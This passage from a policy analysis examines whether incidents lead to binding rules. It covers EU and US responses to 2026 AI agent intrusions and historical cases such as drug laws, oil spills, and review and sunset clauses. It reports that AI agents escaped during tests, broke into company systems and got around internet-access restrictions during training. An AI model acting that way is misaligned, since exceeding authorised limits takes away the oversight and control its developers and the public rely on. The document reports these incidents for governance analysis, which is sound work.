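
A group of organisations and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, urged EU leaders to go further and use all the Commission's powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also wanted the EU to be able to verify what developers tell it about their computing power and test results. The AI Office may struggle to do this with its current staff. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reports that the office has about 125 staff and that the EU waited months to test Anthropic's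 Mythos because of American export controls.

### Whether the AI Act covers a model in testing

The investigations could fail because the AI Act exempts some research and development before a product reaches the market, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents escaped during tests. Before this summer, nobody had to settle whether the exemption covers such cases.

The Commission argues that providers of systemic-risk models must manage risks from the start of the main training run until the model is retired. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Act can be enforced from the testing phase if a provider loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market. Four members of the European Parliament disagree, including Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act. They warn that current rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase".

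Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, explained to Soares that the Act is built like product law, around the moment when a company places something on the market. An unreleased prototype has not reached that point, even if it has broken into a real company's systems.

The Commission's position makes more sense in light of the duty's purpose, because a duty to assess the risk that a model escapes human control would be of little use if it began only after release. The text may support that position less. OpenAI's agent used both an unreleased prototype and another model, and the Commission should have an easier case over the second if OpenAI had already offered it in the EU. Bloomberg's sources also suggest the argument that the incidents show a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

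Even a defeat for the Commission could lead to a rule change, because Parliament and the Council would then know exactly what to amend. For now, the Commission's public position makes an amendment less likely. Regnier has called the rules "fully fit for purpose", so it would be awkward for the Commission to propose changing them.

Parliament and the Council had signed the Omnibus eight days before Hugging Face's disclosure, so they could not add to it as they had after the Grok scandal. Any further amendment would have needed a new proposal from the Commission.

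### Why Congress had passed nothing

The Commission made its August requests under powers it already had, while Congress would have had to create such powers. The requests therefore don't show that the EU legislates faster than the United States. Parliament and the Council, the EU bodies comparable to Congress, had not changed the law in response to the intrusions either.

In Kingdon's terms, Congress had a recognised problem and a drafted solution by late July, but it lacked political agreement. House Speaker Mike Johnson said on 13 September that AI legislation could not be rushed. The next day, President Trump dismissed calls for regulation and called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax". The House had only that week left in session before the November midterm elections.

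The main dispute about the FRONTIER Act was whether it should override state AI laws. As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in transparency, audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office told Saxena that the bill would federalise the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would keep any state law that gives people more protection, but a week later there was still no text. Lieu, who was about to join the Democratic leadership in the House, also opposed making the federal standard a maximum.

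This dispute matters because a weak federal law that broadly pre-empts state laws could leave the public with less protection than no federal law. It could block, for example, the yearly independent audits that Illinois will require from 2028. The intrusion did not settle the dispute, because an alarming event can persuade legislators that they need a law while they still disagree about which government should enforce it.

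By 26 November the AI Kill Switch Act had been in the House Homeland Security Committee for 18 weeks. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote on a combined package in December. In September he called the process "frustratingly slow". Both bills will lapse if this Congress does not pass them before it ends on 3 January, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

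The executive branch could act without Congress. In June, before anyone knew about the intrusions, it used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw public access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a drastic use of an existing power. It lifted the controls at the end of the month. After July, the administration relied mainly on voluntary measures, according to Tam.

The most prominent of these is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The FRONTIER Act covers some of the same subjects, but a company can ignore the accord without breaking the law.

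The intrusions may have contributed to the accord, but the industry's calls for caution came closer to it in time. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for slowing AI development, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him. Because the accord was based on self-regulation, Trump could respond without accepting the mandatory rules he had just rejected.

### What the companies changed themselves

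OpenAI and Anthropic changed their practices before any government required it. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused for two weeks some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), it also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

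The companies also accepted some outside scrutiny. In September, Anthropic committed to letting independent evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same. If they keep these promises, the evaluators may learn more about internal testing than officials could by sending written questions.

These changes affected how developers worked in August more than the Commission's requests did, since a request only obliges a company to answer. But they did not stop another OpenAI agent from getting around restrictions on its internet access during training on 20 September, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI then announced a broader pause for its most capable models. A week later, Reuters reported that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

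A company can reverse any of this without anyone's permission. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in its additional safeguards, which it will judge for itself. A binding rule could require it to show its evidence to a regulator first. The rule would also apply to competitors that have not paused, and some executives may want one for that reason, since a company that slows down alone risks losing customers to those that don't.

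Voluntary changes can also weaken the case for a law, because legislators may conclude that the industry has dealt with the problem. There is no good evidence yet that this has happened in Congress, where Johnson's call not to rush and the dispute over state laws explain the delay well enough.

### Inquiries instead of rules, or too little time

One reading of this record is that frontier AI incidents lead to inquiries but do not change the rules. The evidence so far fits that reading. The Commission, a senator and, according to Virkkunen, several US states have asked questions or opened investigations, while the bills have barely advanced. The FRONTIER Act predates the intrusion, and the AI Kill Switch Act may not cover it.

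But we should expect much the same record at this stage even if a rule is coming. An official with existing powers can open an inquiry in a day, whereas a legislature needs a text and enough votes. Inquiries can also produce evidence for a later rule. For instance, if the Commission learns from its questions that the AI Act doesn't cover internal tests, that would be the strongest argument yet for amending it.

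The earlier cases are a rough guide to how long a binding rule takes. New York enacted its chatbot provision 28 weeks after the Setzer lawsuit, and California took 51 weeks. The EU signed its ban on AI-generated intimate images about 28 weeks after the Grok scandal began. By early December 2026, only 20 weeks had passed since Hugging Face's disclosure, so we can conclude little from the lack of a binding rule by then.

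Within about 12 weeks of the Setzer lawsuit, New York's governor had proposed her plan as part of a budget that legislators had to pass. By March, about 12 weeks after the Grok scandal, both Parliament and the Council had added the ban to a bill with an August deadline. The frontier bills in Congress had sponsors within a week but no comparable deadline to force a vote. Without one, I think a quick federal law is unlikely, although it could still pass in a year-end package.

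The second reading is better supported for now, though Congress has made less progress than legislators had at the same point in the faster cases. If Congress takes as long as California did, a federal law would arrive in early July 2027. If by then Congress has let the bills lapse without reviving them, and the EU has fined companies without amending the AI Act, the claim that incidents produce only inquiries would look much stronger.

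## How often accidents change rules

The AI agent intrusions had produced no binding rule by early December 2026. Whether that is unusual depends on how often accidents change rules. Famous cases are a poor guide, since people remember the accidents that led to a law, partly because histories of the law retell them, and forget most of the others. A fair estimate has to start from a list of accidents that includes the ones that changed nothing.

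### What the AI incident record shows

The AI Incident Database comes close to such a list. It is a public collection of news reports about cases in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed the 962 incidents and 4,743 reports in the database in March 2025. It sorted the incidents by who built the system, who used it and who was harmed, then looked more closely at 48 incidents for which the database's editors had tagged at least one report as a response.

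Those 48 incidents are 5% of the total, but that figure doesn't measure how often lawmakers responded, and the study doesn't report that rate. The editors intended the tag for official statements by the companies responsible, and began using it only in 2023. Richards and colleagues found that 97% of the tagged reports did not fit that definition. Many instead described actions by victims, parents or legislators.

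The study's closest figure to a count of rule changes covers a small group of incidents in which a large technology company had harmed users of its own system. Legislators held the company to account in three of the seven incidents that had responses. But the examples given are uses of existing trading and data laws, so they don't qualify as rule changes.

The clearest legislative reaction came after AI-generated nude images of female students reportedly circulated at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, in 2023. One of the students and her mother lobbied legislators, the state promised a new law, and two members of Congress reintroduced a bill on such images. New Jersey enacted its law in April 2025, about a year and a half after the school learned of the images.

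Incidents in which nobody knew who had built or used the system made up 9% of all incidents but 29% of those with responses. Most involved deepfakes. Richards and colleagues suggest that people demanded new laws because the victims had nobody to hold responsible under the old ones. By contrast, the database held only one response to incidents in which a government had harmed the public, although some of those incidents involved wrongful arrests.

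These figures describe the database better than they describe AI accidents in general, because it relies on English-language news and a few volunteers submitted many of the reports. Companies may also keep accidents secret. Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, 2026) examined 480 incidents from a later version of the database and found that outsiders had discovered 456 of them (95%). They think the database probably misses many cases that companies found and fixed internally. Such cases are unlikely to lead to a law, so the share of all accidents that change rules is probably lower than counts of public incidents suggest. However, these counts may also miss some rule changes, because a law passed two years after an incident may never appear in the news reports about that incident.

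### Regulation without a disaster

An exploratory analysis of the years 2015 to 2025 looked for whatever comes before regulation, whether or not it is an accident. It combined news coverage of AI and nuclear energy with Google search data and a hand-coded list of regulatory events. It had three main findings:

- AI regulatory events rose from 0.15 a month to 1.00 a month after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. News coverage of AI was unusually positive in that period. Once the analysis took searches into account, the volume of coverage did not help to predict regulation.
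- Public searches predicted more positive coverage (p = 0.006), but coverage did not predict searches (p = 0.905). Journalists may therefore have followed public interest more than they created it.
- AI regulation accelerated without a major disaster, whereas nuclear power and most other hazardous industries got effective regulation only after one.

The evidence is limited. A rate of 0.15 a month means only about 14 regulatory events in the nearly eight years before ChatGPT, so coding a few of them differently could change the result. The count also mixes binding rules with other events, such as national strategies. The statistical tests could not show whether public attention leads to regulation or whether attention, coverage and regulation rose together because the technology had improved.

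The comparison with nuclear energy is also limited because the data begin four years after the last major reactor accident, at Fukushima in 2011, so they can't show how nuclear regulation responds to a disaster. The analysis gives some support to the more modest claim that governments can start regulating a technology because it has become prominent.

An accident may still affect what the rules contain. Lupo (2023) argues in *Risky Artificial Intelligence* that accidents help regulators prepare rules by revealing how a complex technology fails in use. Regulators often can't learn this beforehand, because the system is too complicated or its maker keeps the details secret.

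His examples from aviation and the oil industry show that either a series of accidents or a single one can lead to new rules. In 2008 the International Civil Aviation Organization introduced a programme to improve the English of pilots and air traffic controllers, based on an analysis of seven accidents between 1976 and 2001 that had killed 1,460 people. After a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain moved responsibility for offshore safety away from the department that also promoted oil production.

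If Lupo is right that an accident can shape a rule written decades later, a list of laws passed soon after accidents will miss some of the accidents' influence. But he draws his examples from literature about accidents that did lead to new rules, so they don't show how often accidents change rules.

### Why famous cases mislead

Such examples suffer from selection bias, which arises when the way someone picks cases makes a pattern look stronger than it is. Suppose a historian studies 50 safety reforms and finds that 40 of them (80%) followed an accident. If there were 2,000 accidents over the same period, only 40 of those (2%) led to a reform. Someone who wants to know how likely a new accident is to lead to reform needs the 2% figure, because the 80% is only the share of reforms that followed an accident.

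Accidents can still be important even if the percentage is low. To judge whether they are, the historian also needs to know how often reforms happen without one. Suppose that each of the 2,000 accidents happened in a different year or industry, and that the remaining 10 reforms happened in another 8,000 industry-years without an accident. Suppose also that 100 of the accidents were disasters, which account for 30 of the reforms.

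| Group | Number | Followed by a reform | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accidents | 2,000 | 40 | 2% |
| Disasters | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Smaller accidents | 1,900 | 10 | 0.5% |
| Industry-years without an accident | 8,000 | 10 | 0.125% |

In this invented example, an accident makes reform 16 times as likely, although 98% of accidents don't lead to reform. These figures are averages, and the effects of disasters and smaller accidents differ greatly. Comparing an accident with others of similar severity therefore gives a better prediction of its effect.

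The word "followed" can mislead too. If the 2,000 accidents happened over 50 years, there was one every nine days on average, so almost any reform would have followed an accident somewhere, even if the two were unrelated. An accident therefore has to pass the same four-question test as any other claimed trigger.

Much of the research on accidents and regulation starts from accidents known to have affected regulation. Matejova's *Silver Linings*, for example, studies some of the most influential oil spills, including the *Torrey Canyon* and *Exxon Valdez*. Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) acknowledge doing the same in *Recalibrating risk*, the concluding chapter of *Policy Shock*. That volume compares oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crashes in the United States, Europe and Japan. They chose cases in which regulation typically did change because they wanted to know how it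 changes, which is a reasonable design for that question. They also quote a complaint by the political scientists Daniel Carpenter and Gisela Sin that the link between crises and regulation "remains virtually unexamined".

Balleisen and colleagues write that mass shootings in the United States and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy perhaps led to no significant regulatory change. Katrina is debatable, since Congress reorganised the federal emergency agency in 2006, but that changed the government's duties more than anyone else's. Balleisen and colleagues also cite the 1990 programme to reduce acid rain as an example of regulatory change that needed no crisis.

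Three well-known American cases can still show what an accident adds to a law, though they should not be treated as typical. The table compares them with the Deepwater Horizon spill, a larger accident after which Congress passed no comparable law.

| Accident | Bill already waiting | From accident to statute |
|---|---|---|
| Elixir Sulfanilamide, October 1937 | Food and drug bill, first introduced in 1933 | 8 months |
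| Thalidomide, in American news from July 1962 | Drug bill, introduced in April 1961 | 12 weeks |
| *Exxon Valdez*, March 1989 | Oil spill liability bills, since the mid-1970s | 17 months |
| Deepwater Horizon, April 2010 | Energy leasing bill, introduced in September 2009 | No comparable statute |

### Elixir Sulfanilamide and the 1938 drug law

In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted to sell sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, as a liquid. Its chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a sweet-tasting poison also used in antifreeze. The company tested the mixture for flavour but not for safety, and the medicine killed more than 100 people, many of them children.

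Massengill had broken almost no laws. The 1906 food and drug act didn't require anyone to test a medicine before selling it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the product only because the word "elixir" falsely implied that it contained alcohol. If the company had called it a "solution", the FDA would have had no legal basis for the seizures.

Versions of a bill to replace the 1906 act had been before Congress since 1933. One failed in 1936, largely because of a dispute over whether the FDA or the Federal Trade Commission should police drug advertising. Another passed the Senate in March 1937 and was waiting in the House when the deaths began.

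The accident sped this bill up and also changed what it required. Earlier versions did not require companies to show the government that a new drug was safe before selling it. Congress asked the agriculture secretary, who then oversaw the FDA, to report on the deaths, and in November he recommended controls on new drugs before sale. Legislators added them to the bill, and President Roosevelt signed it in June 1938. Under the law, a company had to submit its safety evidence to the FDA and could sell the drug after 60 days unless the agency objected.

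The deaths very likely triggered the safety review, because it was absent from the earlier drafts and directly addresses what went wrong. It is less certain that they explain the rest of the act. In March 1938 Congress settled the advertising dispute with a separate law that gave most regulation of advertising to the Federal Trade Commission. This removed an old obstacle to the act, so a weaker version might have passed at about the same time without the accident.

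### Thalidomide and the 1962 amendments

The 1962 amendments also began with a different concern, the price of prescription drugs. Senator Estes Kefauver opened hearings on drug prices in December 1959, and his 1961 bill would have forced companies to license patented drugs to competitors after three years and required proof that a drug worked. By June 1962 the Senate Judiciary Committee had weakened the bill so much that Kefauver disowned it.

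Thalidomide was a sedative that many pregnant women outside the United States took for nausea. It caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children worldwide, and its German manufacturer withdrew it in November 1961. In the United States, Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, had kept the drug off the market by repeatedly asking for more evidence. The company seeking US approval had nevertheless given it to more than 1,000 American doctors to try on patients.

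The German withdrawal had little effect on Congress for more than seven months. Then Kefauver's staff took Kelsey's story to the *Washington Post*, which published an article about her on 15 July 1962. President Kennedy soon asked for a stronger bill and signed the amendments on 10 October. The delay suggests that a disaster abroad may not change the law until someone at home connects it to a pending bill.

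The content of the amendments matches the accident only in part:

- Companies had to get patients' consent before giving them experimental drugs, with some exceptions. This fits the case well, because some American women had taken thalidomide without knowing that it was experimental.
- The FDA had to approve a drug before its sale, whereas previously an application took effect automatically if the agency did nothing. This also fits, since Kelsey had needed to keep restarting the 60-day clock.
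- Companies had to prove that their drugs worked. Thalidomide worked as a sedative, and the problem was that it wasn't safe, so this requirement came from Kefauver's earlier work.

The provisions on patents and prices, which were Kefauver's original concern, did not become law. The accident therefore helped the parts of the bill that legislators could present as safety measures, even those that had little to do with the harm.

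West Germany had thousands of thalidomide victims, far more than the United States, but did not require full approval of new drugs until it passed a law in 1976. The number of victims therefore doesn't determine how fast a legislature acts. Kefauver's unfinished bill is a plausible reason the United States acted faster, though the two countries also differed in other ways.

### Two oil spills

The *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska on 24 March 1989 and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. According to the publisher's summary of Birkland's *After Disaster*, public outrage over the visible damage ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil spill legislation. The main dispute was whether a federal liability law should override stricter state laws. Supporters of the FRONTIER Act on AI later disagreed over the same kind of question.

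The tanker *Argo Merchant* broke up off Massachusetts in December 1976 and spilled more than 7 million gallons of oil. This earlier spill contributed to a 1978 law on tanker safety but did not end the deadlock over the liability bills. Winds had carried most of the oil out to sea, so there were few pictures of blackened beaches and dying birds.

After the *Exxon Valdez* spill, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which let states keep their stricter liability laws, raised the federal limits on shipowners' liability, and required spill response plans and double hulls on new tankers. One section banned tankers from Prince William Sound, where the accident happened, if they had spilled more than a million gallons after 22 March 1989, two days before the accident. Few laws identify the event that prompted them so precisely. The proposals for liability rules were much older than the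 spill, but Congress had been unable to agree on them.

The Deepwater Horizon explosion in April 2010 killed 11 workers and released more than ten times as much oil into the Gulf of Mexico as the Exxon Valdez had spilled in Alaska in 1989. The House had been considering a bill to change offshore leasing since 2009. After the explosion, it added safety and liability provisions and passed the bill 209 to 193 in July 2010, but the Senate never voted on it. The main statute Congress passed in response came in 2012. It directed most of the resulting water pollution penalties to the Gulf states and did not tighten drilling safety.

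The drilling rules did change, however. The Interior Department broke up the agency that had both promoted and regulated offshore drilling, and issued an emergency safety rule within six months. It added stricter requirements for controlling wells in 2016 and relaxed some of them in 2019. Counting only statutes would miss these changes, which followed the largest marine oil spill in American history.

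The 1990 act may have reduced the pressure for a new law in 2010. It already made the companies responsible for the clean-up, and BP agreed in June to set aside $20 billion for claims. The Interior Department could also deal with much of the safety problem under its existing powers. The proposal to remove the limit on companies' liability divided senators, partly because smaller drilling firms might not have been able to get insurance.

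### When an accident leads to a rule

In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, Birkland (1998) found that most of the sudden disasters he studied changed which issues dominated discussion in their field. Changing a rule is much harder than changing the discussion. After an accident, groups that want reform try to draw more people into the argument, while their opponents try to keep it small, so the result depends partly on how well each side is organised.

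Visible damage helps reformers. Birkland contrasts the *Exxon Valdez* with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, whose effects were hard to see and whose political results were less concrete. The nuclear debate was already highly polarised, so the accident probably changed fewer minds. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission still tightened many of its own safety requirements afterwards, much as the Interior Department did in 2010.

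Surprise also affects how people react to an accident. Wiener (2014), an editor of *Policy Shock*, argues that people judge an event against the level of risk they are used to, so an accident may cause more outrage in a safer society. He adds that a reaction is more likely when there is an identifiable victim and villain. People are used to car crashes and often blame the driver, which could help explain why 41 Tesla crashes in the AI Incident Database attracted fewer demands for new law than one case of fake images at a school.

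Lawmakers seem to react faster to an accident when a bill is already drafted, as Kingdon's theory would predict. A draft doesn't guarantee a law, since bills were also waiting when the *Argo Merchant* and Deepwater Horizon spills happened. The accident also has to weaken whatever is blocking the bill. In 1962 the thalidomide story made it politically risky for senators to oppose stronger drug controls, but the Deepwater Horizon spill in 2010 did not resolve the dispute over unlimited liability.

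If an agency responds to an accident under its existing powers, a new statute may seem less urgent. However, the agency's rule may be easier to reverse than a statute, as the 2019 changes to drilling safety show.

These conditions come from a small number of cases, most of which scholars chose because a reaction followed, so they are better suited to explaining a reaction than to predicting one. The chatbot deaths met most of them, for example, but so did the Deepwater Horizon spill, which had sympathetic victims, an obvious culprit and months of live video from the leaking well.

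Even a formal response may change little in practice. *Policy Shock* describes reactions that range from stricter standards and new agencies to cosmetic measures that hide inaction. Counting every law passed after an accident as a reform would therefore overstate the effect of accidents, even if the list of accidents were complete.

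## How often scheduled reviews and expiry dates change rules

Accidents are unpredictable and most don't lead to rule changes, so legislators often require a law to be reviewed on a set date. The effect of that requirement depends mostly on what happens if everyone ignores it.

| Design | If nobody acts | Who then has to do something |
|---|---|---|
| Review clause | The rule stays | Whoever wants to change the rule |
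| Review with a duty to decide | The rule stays, but a court can order a decision | Whoever wants a decision, by suing |
| Sunset clause | The rule lapses | Whoever wants to keep the rule |

A rule can be much more likely to survive if it continues by default than if it expires by default. Suppose the House, the Senate and the president would each support a US federal rule with a probability of 80%, independently of one another. Under a sunset clause, the rule survives only if all three agree to renew it, which has a probability of 0.8³, or about 51%. Under a review clause, it disappears only if all three agree to repeal it, which has a probability of 0.2³, or less than 1%. In practice the three tend to agree more often than this calculation assumes, which narrows the gap, but it remains large.

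Holding reviews more often does little to close this gap. Even with a non-binding report every year, opponents of the rule still have to win the same three votes. Frequency matters much more under a sunset clause, because the rule could lapse each time it comes up for renewal. In the same example, the rule has only about a 26% chance of surviving two renewals.

### Reviews that end in a report

The best count of American reviews comes from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Reexamining Regulations* (2007) covered nine agencies, which reported completing more than 1,300 mandatory and discretionary reviews of existing rules between 2001 and 2006. Mandatory reviews most often left the rule unchanged, while officials said that discretionary reviews more often led to action.

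Many of the mandatory reviews came from Section 610 of the Regulatory Flexibility Act, which tells agencies to re-examine, within ten years, rules with a large effect on small businesses. The Agriculture Department's marketing service completed 11 of these reviews and changed nothing. In nine cases it explained that it had already amended the rule "numerous times" in response to changes in the industry, which could not wait ten years for a review. Another agency received no public comments on a rule, did no further analysis and concluded that the rule was fine. The Congressional Research Service's *Reexamining Rules* adds that some agencies avoided reviews altogether by arguing that the statute behind a rule, not the rule itself, affected small businesses.

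GAO also looked at 64 changes to existing rules that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) listed in December 2006. EPA attributed 63 of them to its own discretion.

These figures probably make discretionary reviews look better than they are. An agency tends to start one when a company has petitioned for a change or the agency's staff have noticed a problem, so the rule is already likely to be amended. Agencies also often didn't publish discretionary reviews that changed nothing. The figure of 63 out of 64 is a share of changes, so it doesn't show how many discretionary reviews ended without one.

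The same problem affects a later, more favorable result. In 2011 President Obama ordered agencies to plan reviews of their significant rules, but let them choose which ones. GAO's *Reexamining Regulations* (2014) found that more than 90% of 246 completed analyses led agencies to revise, clarify or remove regulatory text. But the agencies had planned more than 650 analyses, and GAO counted only those on which they had taken final action by August 2013. The order usefully got agencies to deal with rules they already had doubts about, but the result doesn't show that a fixed schedule would get them to deal with rules they would prefer to leave alone.

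One mandatory review led to much more change than the others. Congress requires bank regulators to look for outdated or unduly burdensome rules every ten years. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation credited this review with at least four changes to its rules. Together with other regulators, it also sent Congress more than 180 proposals, which led to a law that reduced burdens on banks in nine areas. Banks had an obvious interest in the outcome and were well organised to pursue it, which may explain why this report wasn't ignored.

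Reviews also take staff time that an agency needs for other work. After a series of mining accidents in 2006, Congress passed a new safety law, and the mine safety agency carried out fewer reviews because its staff were writing the rules the law required. An accident can therefore speed up one rule change while delaying the scheduled review of other rules.

European reviews have a similar record. *Ex-post review of EU legislation* (European Court of Auditors, 2018) found that 32 of 34 recent laws in four policy areas had a review clause. The auditors also checked 85 completed reviews and found that 69 were late, by just over a year on average across the sample. The Commission sent its reports to Parliament and the Council, but within six months of publication Parliament had reacted to only 17 of 77 reports and the Council to 27.

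In one of the auditors' examples, a Commission review acknowledged in November 2013 that the official car emissions test might not represent real driving, so cars could exceed the legal limits on the road. Two months later, the Commission ignored this finding in its impact assessment for a new proposal on vehicle emissions. The Volkswagen scandal broke in September 2015, when the public learned that the company had programmed its cars to recognise the test. The review had identified the test's weakness 22 months earlier, though not the fraud.

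Some reports do have an effect later. In the Commission's work programme for 2017, 27 of 32 legislative initiatives drew on earlier reviews. The reviews may not have caused these initiatives, since the Commission had committed itself to evaluating old laws before proposing changes. The figure suggests that reviews are more useful for informing legislation that officials have already decided to pursue than for persuading them to legislate.

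The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, is a good test because it is prominent and has already had two reviews. Article 97 requires a public report by 25 May 2020 and every four years after that. The first report came a month late. *Two years of the GDPR* (European Commission, 2020) explains that the Commission concluded it was too early to propose revisions. In the report, the Commission also found that national authorities needed a better way to handle cross-border cases.

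Three years later, in July 2023, the European Commission proposed a separate regulation on procedure for such cases. The Commission's *Second Report on the application of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2024) traces the proposal both to the 2020 finding and to a list of problems that the data protection authorities had submitted in October 2022. Parliament and the Council adopted the regulation in November 2025, more than five years after the first report. The review may well have contributed, but it set no deadline, and the authorities' complaints would probably have led to something similar.

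The second report again emphasized guidance and consistent enforcement. Some earlier advice had had no effect. For example, the Commission called for guidelines on scientific research in 2020, and researchers and companies were still asking for them in 2024. The Commission eventually proposed substantial amendments to the GDPR in November 2025, as part of the same campaign to simplify digital law that produced the AI Omnibus.

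### Reviews that a court can enforce

The US Clean Air Act has a stronger kind of review. Since 1977 it has required EPA to review its air-quality standards for six common pollutants every five years and revise them where appropriate. The first reviews were due by the end of 1980. Anyone can sue the agency for missing a deadline. In a 1989 case about sulphur dioxide, a federal appeals court held that judges could order EPA to decide whether to revise a standard, but could not tell it what to decide.

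The table shows EPA's decisions on the health-based standards from the first deadline to the end of 2020.

| Pollutant | EPA changed the standard | EPA kept the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate matter | 1987, 1997, 2006, 2012 | 2020 |
| Ozone | 1997, 2008, 2015 | 1993, 2020 |
| Lead | 2008 | 2016 |
| Nitrogen dioxide | 2010 | 1985, 1996, 2018 |
| Sulphur dioxide | 2010 | 1996, 2019 |
| Carbon monoxide | None | 1985, 1994, 2011 |

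Nine five-yearly deadlines passed in that period, so EPA should have completed 54 reviews. Despite its duty to decide, it completed only 22, and it changed the standard in ten of those, or almost half.

Lead is the clearest case. EPA set a limit of 1.5 micrograms per cubic metre of air in 1978 and studied the subject again in the 1980s, but never made a formal decision. An environmental group in Missouri, where a large smelter was polluting the town of Herculaneum, sued in 2004. The next year a federal court ordered EPA to finish its review by September 2008, and in October 2008 the agency cut the limit to 0.15. It chose a lower limit because evidence that small amounts of lead harm children had been accumulating for years. The lawsuit probably prompted EPA to act when it did, since the agency had already missed five deadlines.

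These reviews change standards partly because people can sue, and partly because EPA has to meet a fairly clear criterion. The Act requires a standard that protects public health with an adequate margin of safety, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that EPA may not consider the cost of compliance when setting it. An independent scientific committee advises on each review, and EPA must explain any important departure from the committee's advice. To keep an old standard, EPA therefore has to show that it still meets the criterion. If the criterion were vaguer, a court could still force EPA to make a decision, but EPA could more easily justify leaving the standard unchanged.

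Rules can also change ahead of schedule for political reasons. In December 2020 EPA kept its yearly limit for fine particles at 12 micrograms per cubic meter. Under a new president it reconsidered that decision and lowered the limit to 9 in February 2024, before the next review was due. The change of government explains that revision better than the five-year review cycle does.

The EU's General Court has enforced a similar duty at least once, in a case about delegated acts, but the process took years. A 2012 law on biocides (chemicals that kill pests and microbes) required the Commission to adopt criteria for identifying hormone-disrupting substances by 13 December 2013. The Commission missed the deadline, arguing that it first needed an impact assessment. Sweden sued, and in December 2015 the court ruled that the Commission had unlawfully failed to act. The Commission did not adopt the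 criteria for biocides until September 2017, almost four years after the deadline.

### Rules that expire

The most regular American example of a sunset clause is the one on the fees that drug companies pay the FDA to review their products. Congress created the fees in 1992, when companies were complaining about slow approvals. It limited them to five years and has since renewed them six times.

| Renewal | What Congress attached |
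|---|---|
| 1997 | Six more months of market protection for drugs that companies test in children; faster review for serious diseases |
| 2002 | The renewal formed part of a bioterrorism law; fees could now pay for some safety monitoring after approval |
| 2007 | FDA powers to order safety studies and label changes after approval; publication of clinical trial results |
| 2012 | New fees for generic drugs; a faster route for "breakthrough" treatments; more warning of drug shortages |
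| 2017 | Tests in children for some adult cancer drugs; hearing aids without a prescription |
| 2022 | Very little, though Congress passed several of the abandoned provisions three months later |

The sunset clause never ended the fees, although the 1997 renewal came seven weeks late. But Congress had to pass a renewal bill every five years, and legislators used these bills to make changes that might otherwise have waited much longer. For example, Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in September 2004 because it increased the risk of heart attacks. In 2007, days before the fees were due to expire, Congress passed a law that strengthened the FDA's powers over approved drugs. The scandal shaped much of the law, but Congress passed it when it did because of the expiry date.

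The FDA's fees survived because nobody with much influence wanted them to lapse. Without them, the agency would have had to dismiss reviewers, and companies would have waited longer for approvals. By contrast, opponents of the federal assault weapons ban wanted it to expire, so in 2004 they only had to prevent a vote. A sunset clause thus forces a decision when a lapse would hurt both sides, but if one side would gain from the lapse, the clause mostly helps that side.

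States have tried expiry dates on a larger scale. In 1976 Colorado passed the first general sunset law, which closed regulatory agencies unless legislators renewed them. About three dozen states had similar laws by the early 1980s, but roughly a dozen later repealed or suspended theirs. The reviews took up a lot of legislators' time, and important agencies nearly always survived.

### Romano and Coffee on laws made in a crisis

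Two American law professors have argued over whether laws that follow a crisis should expire. In *Regulating in the Dark* (2012), Roberta Romano of Yale argues that Congress passes major financial laws after a crash, when it knows least about the causes and is under the most pressure to act. These laws often contain mistakes, and American legislation is hard to undo. She would therefore have them expire after a fixed period unless Congress reconsidered and renewed them. By then, people would know more about how the laws worked. She would also give regulators more freedom to grant exemptions in the meantime.

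Romano's main example is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in July 2002 after the frauds at Enron and WorldCom. It required auditors to report on companies' internal financial controls, which proved much more expensive than expected, especially for small firms. The Securities and Exchange Commission repeatedly postponed this requirement for the smallest listed companies, and Congress exempted them permanently in 2010. She argues that a sunset clause would have made Congress face the problem sooner.

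John Coffee of Columbia replied the same year in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*. He starts from the economist Mancur Olson's observation that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. Banks lobby all the time, whereas investors and taxpayers take an interest only after a disaster. Coffee describes a "regulatory sine curve", in which regulation tightens after a crash and loosens as public attention fades. A sunset clause would put the decisive vote in the quiet years, when industry is strongest. Industry could also win by blocking a renewal in one chamber, instead of having to get a repeal through both.

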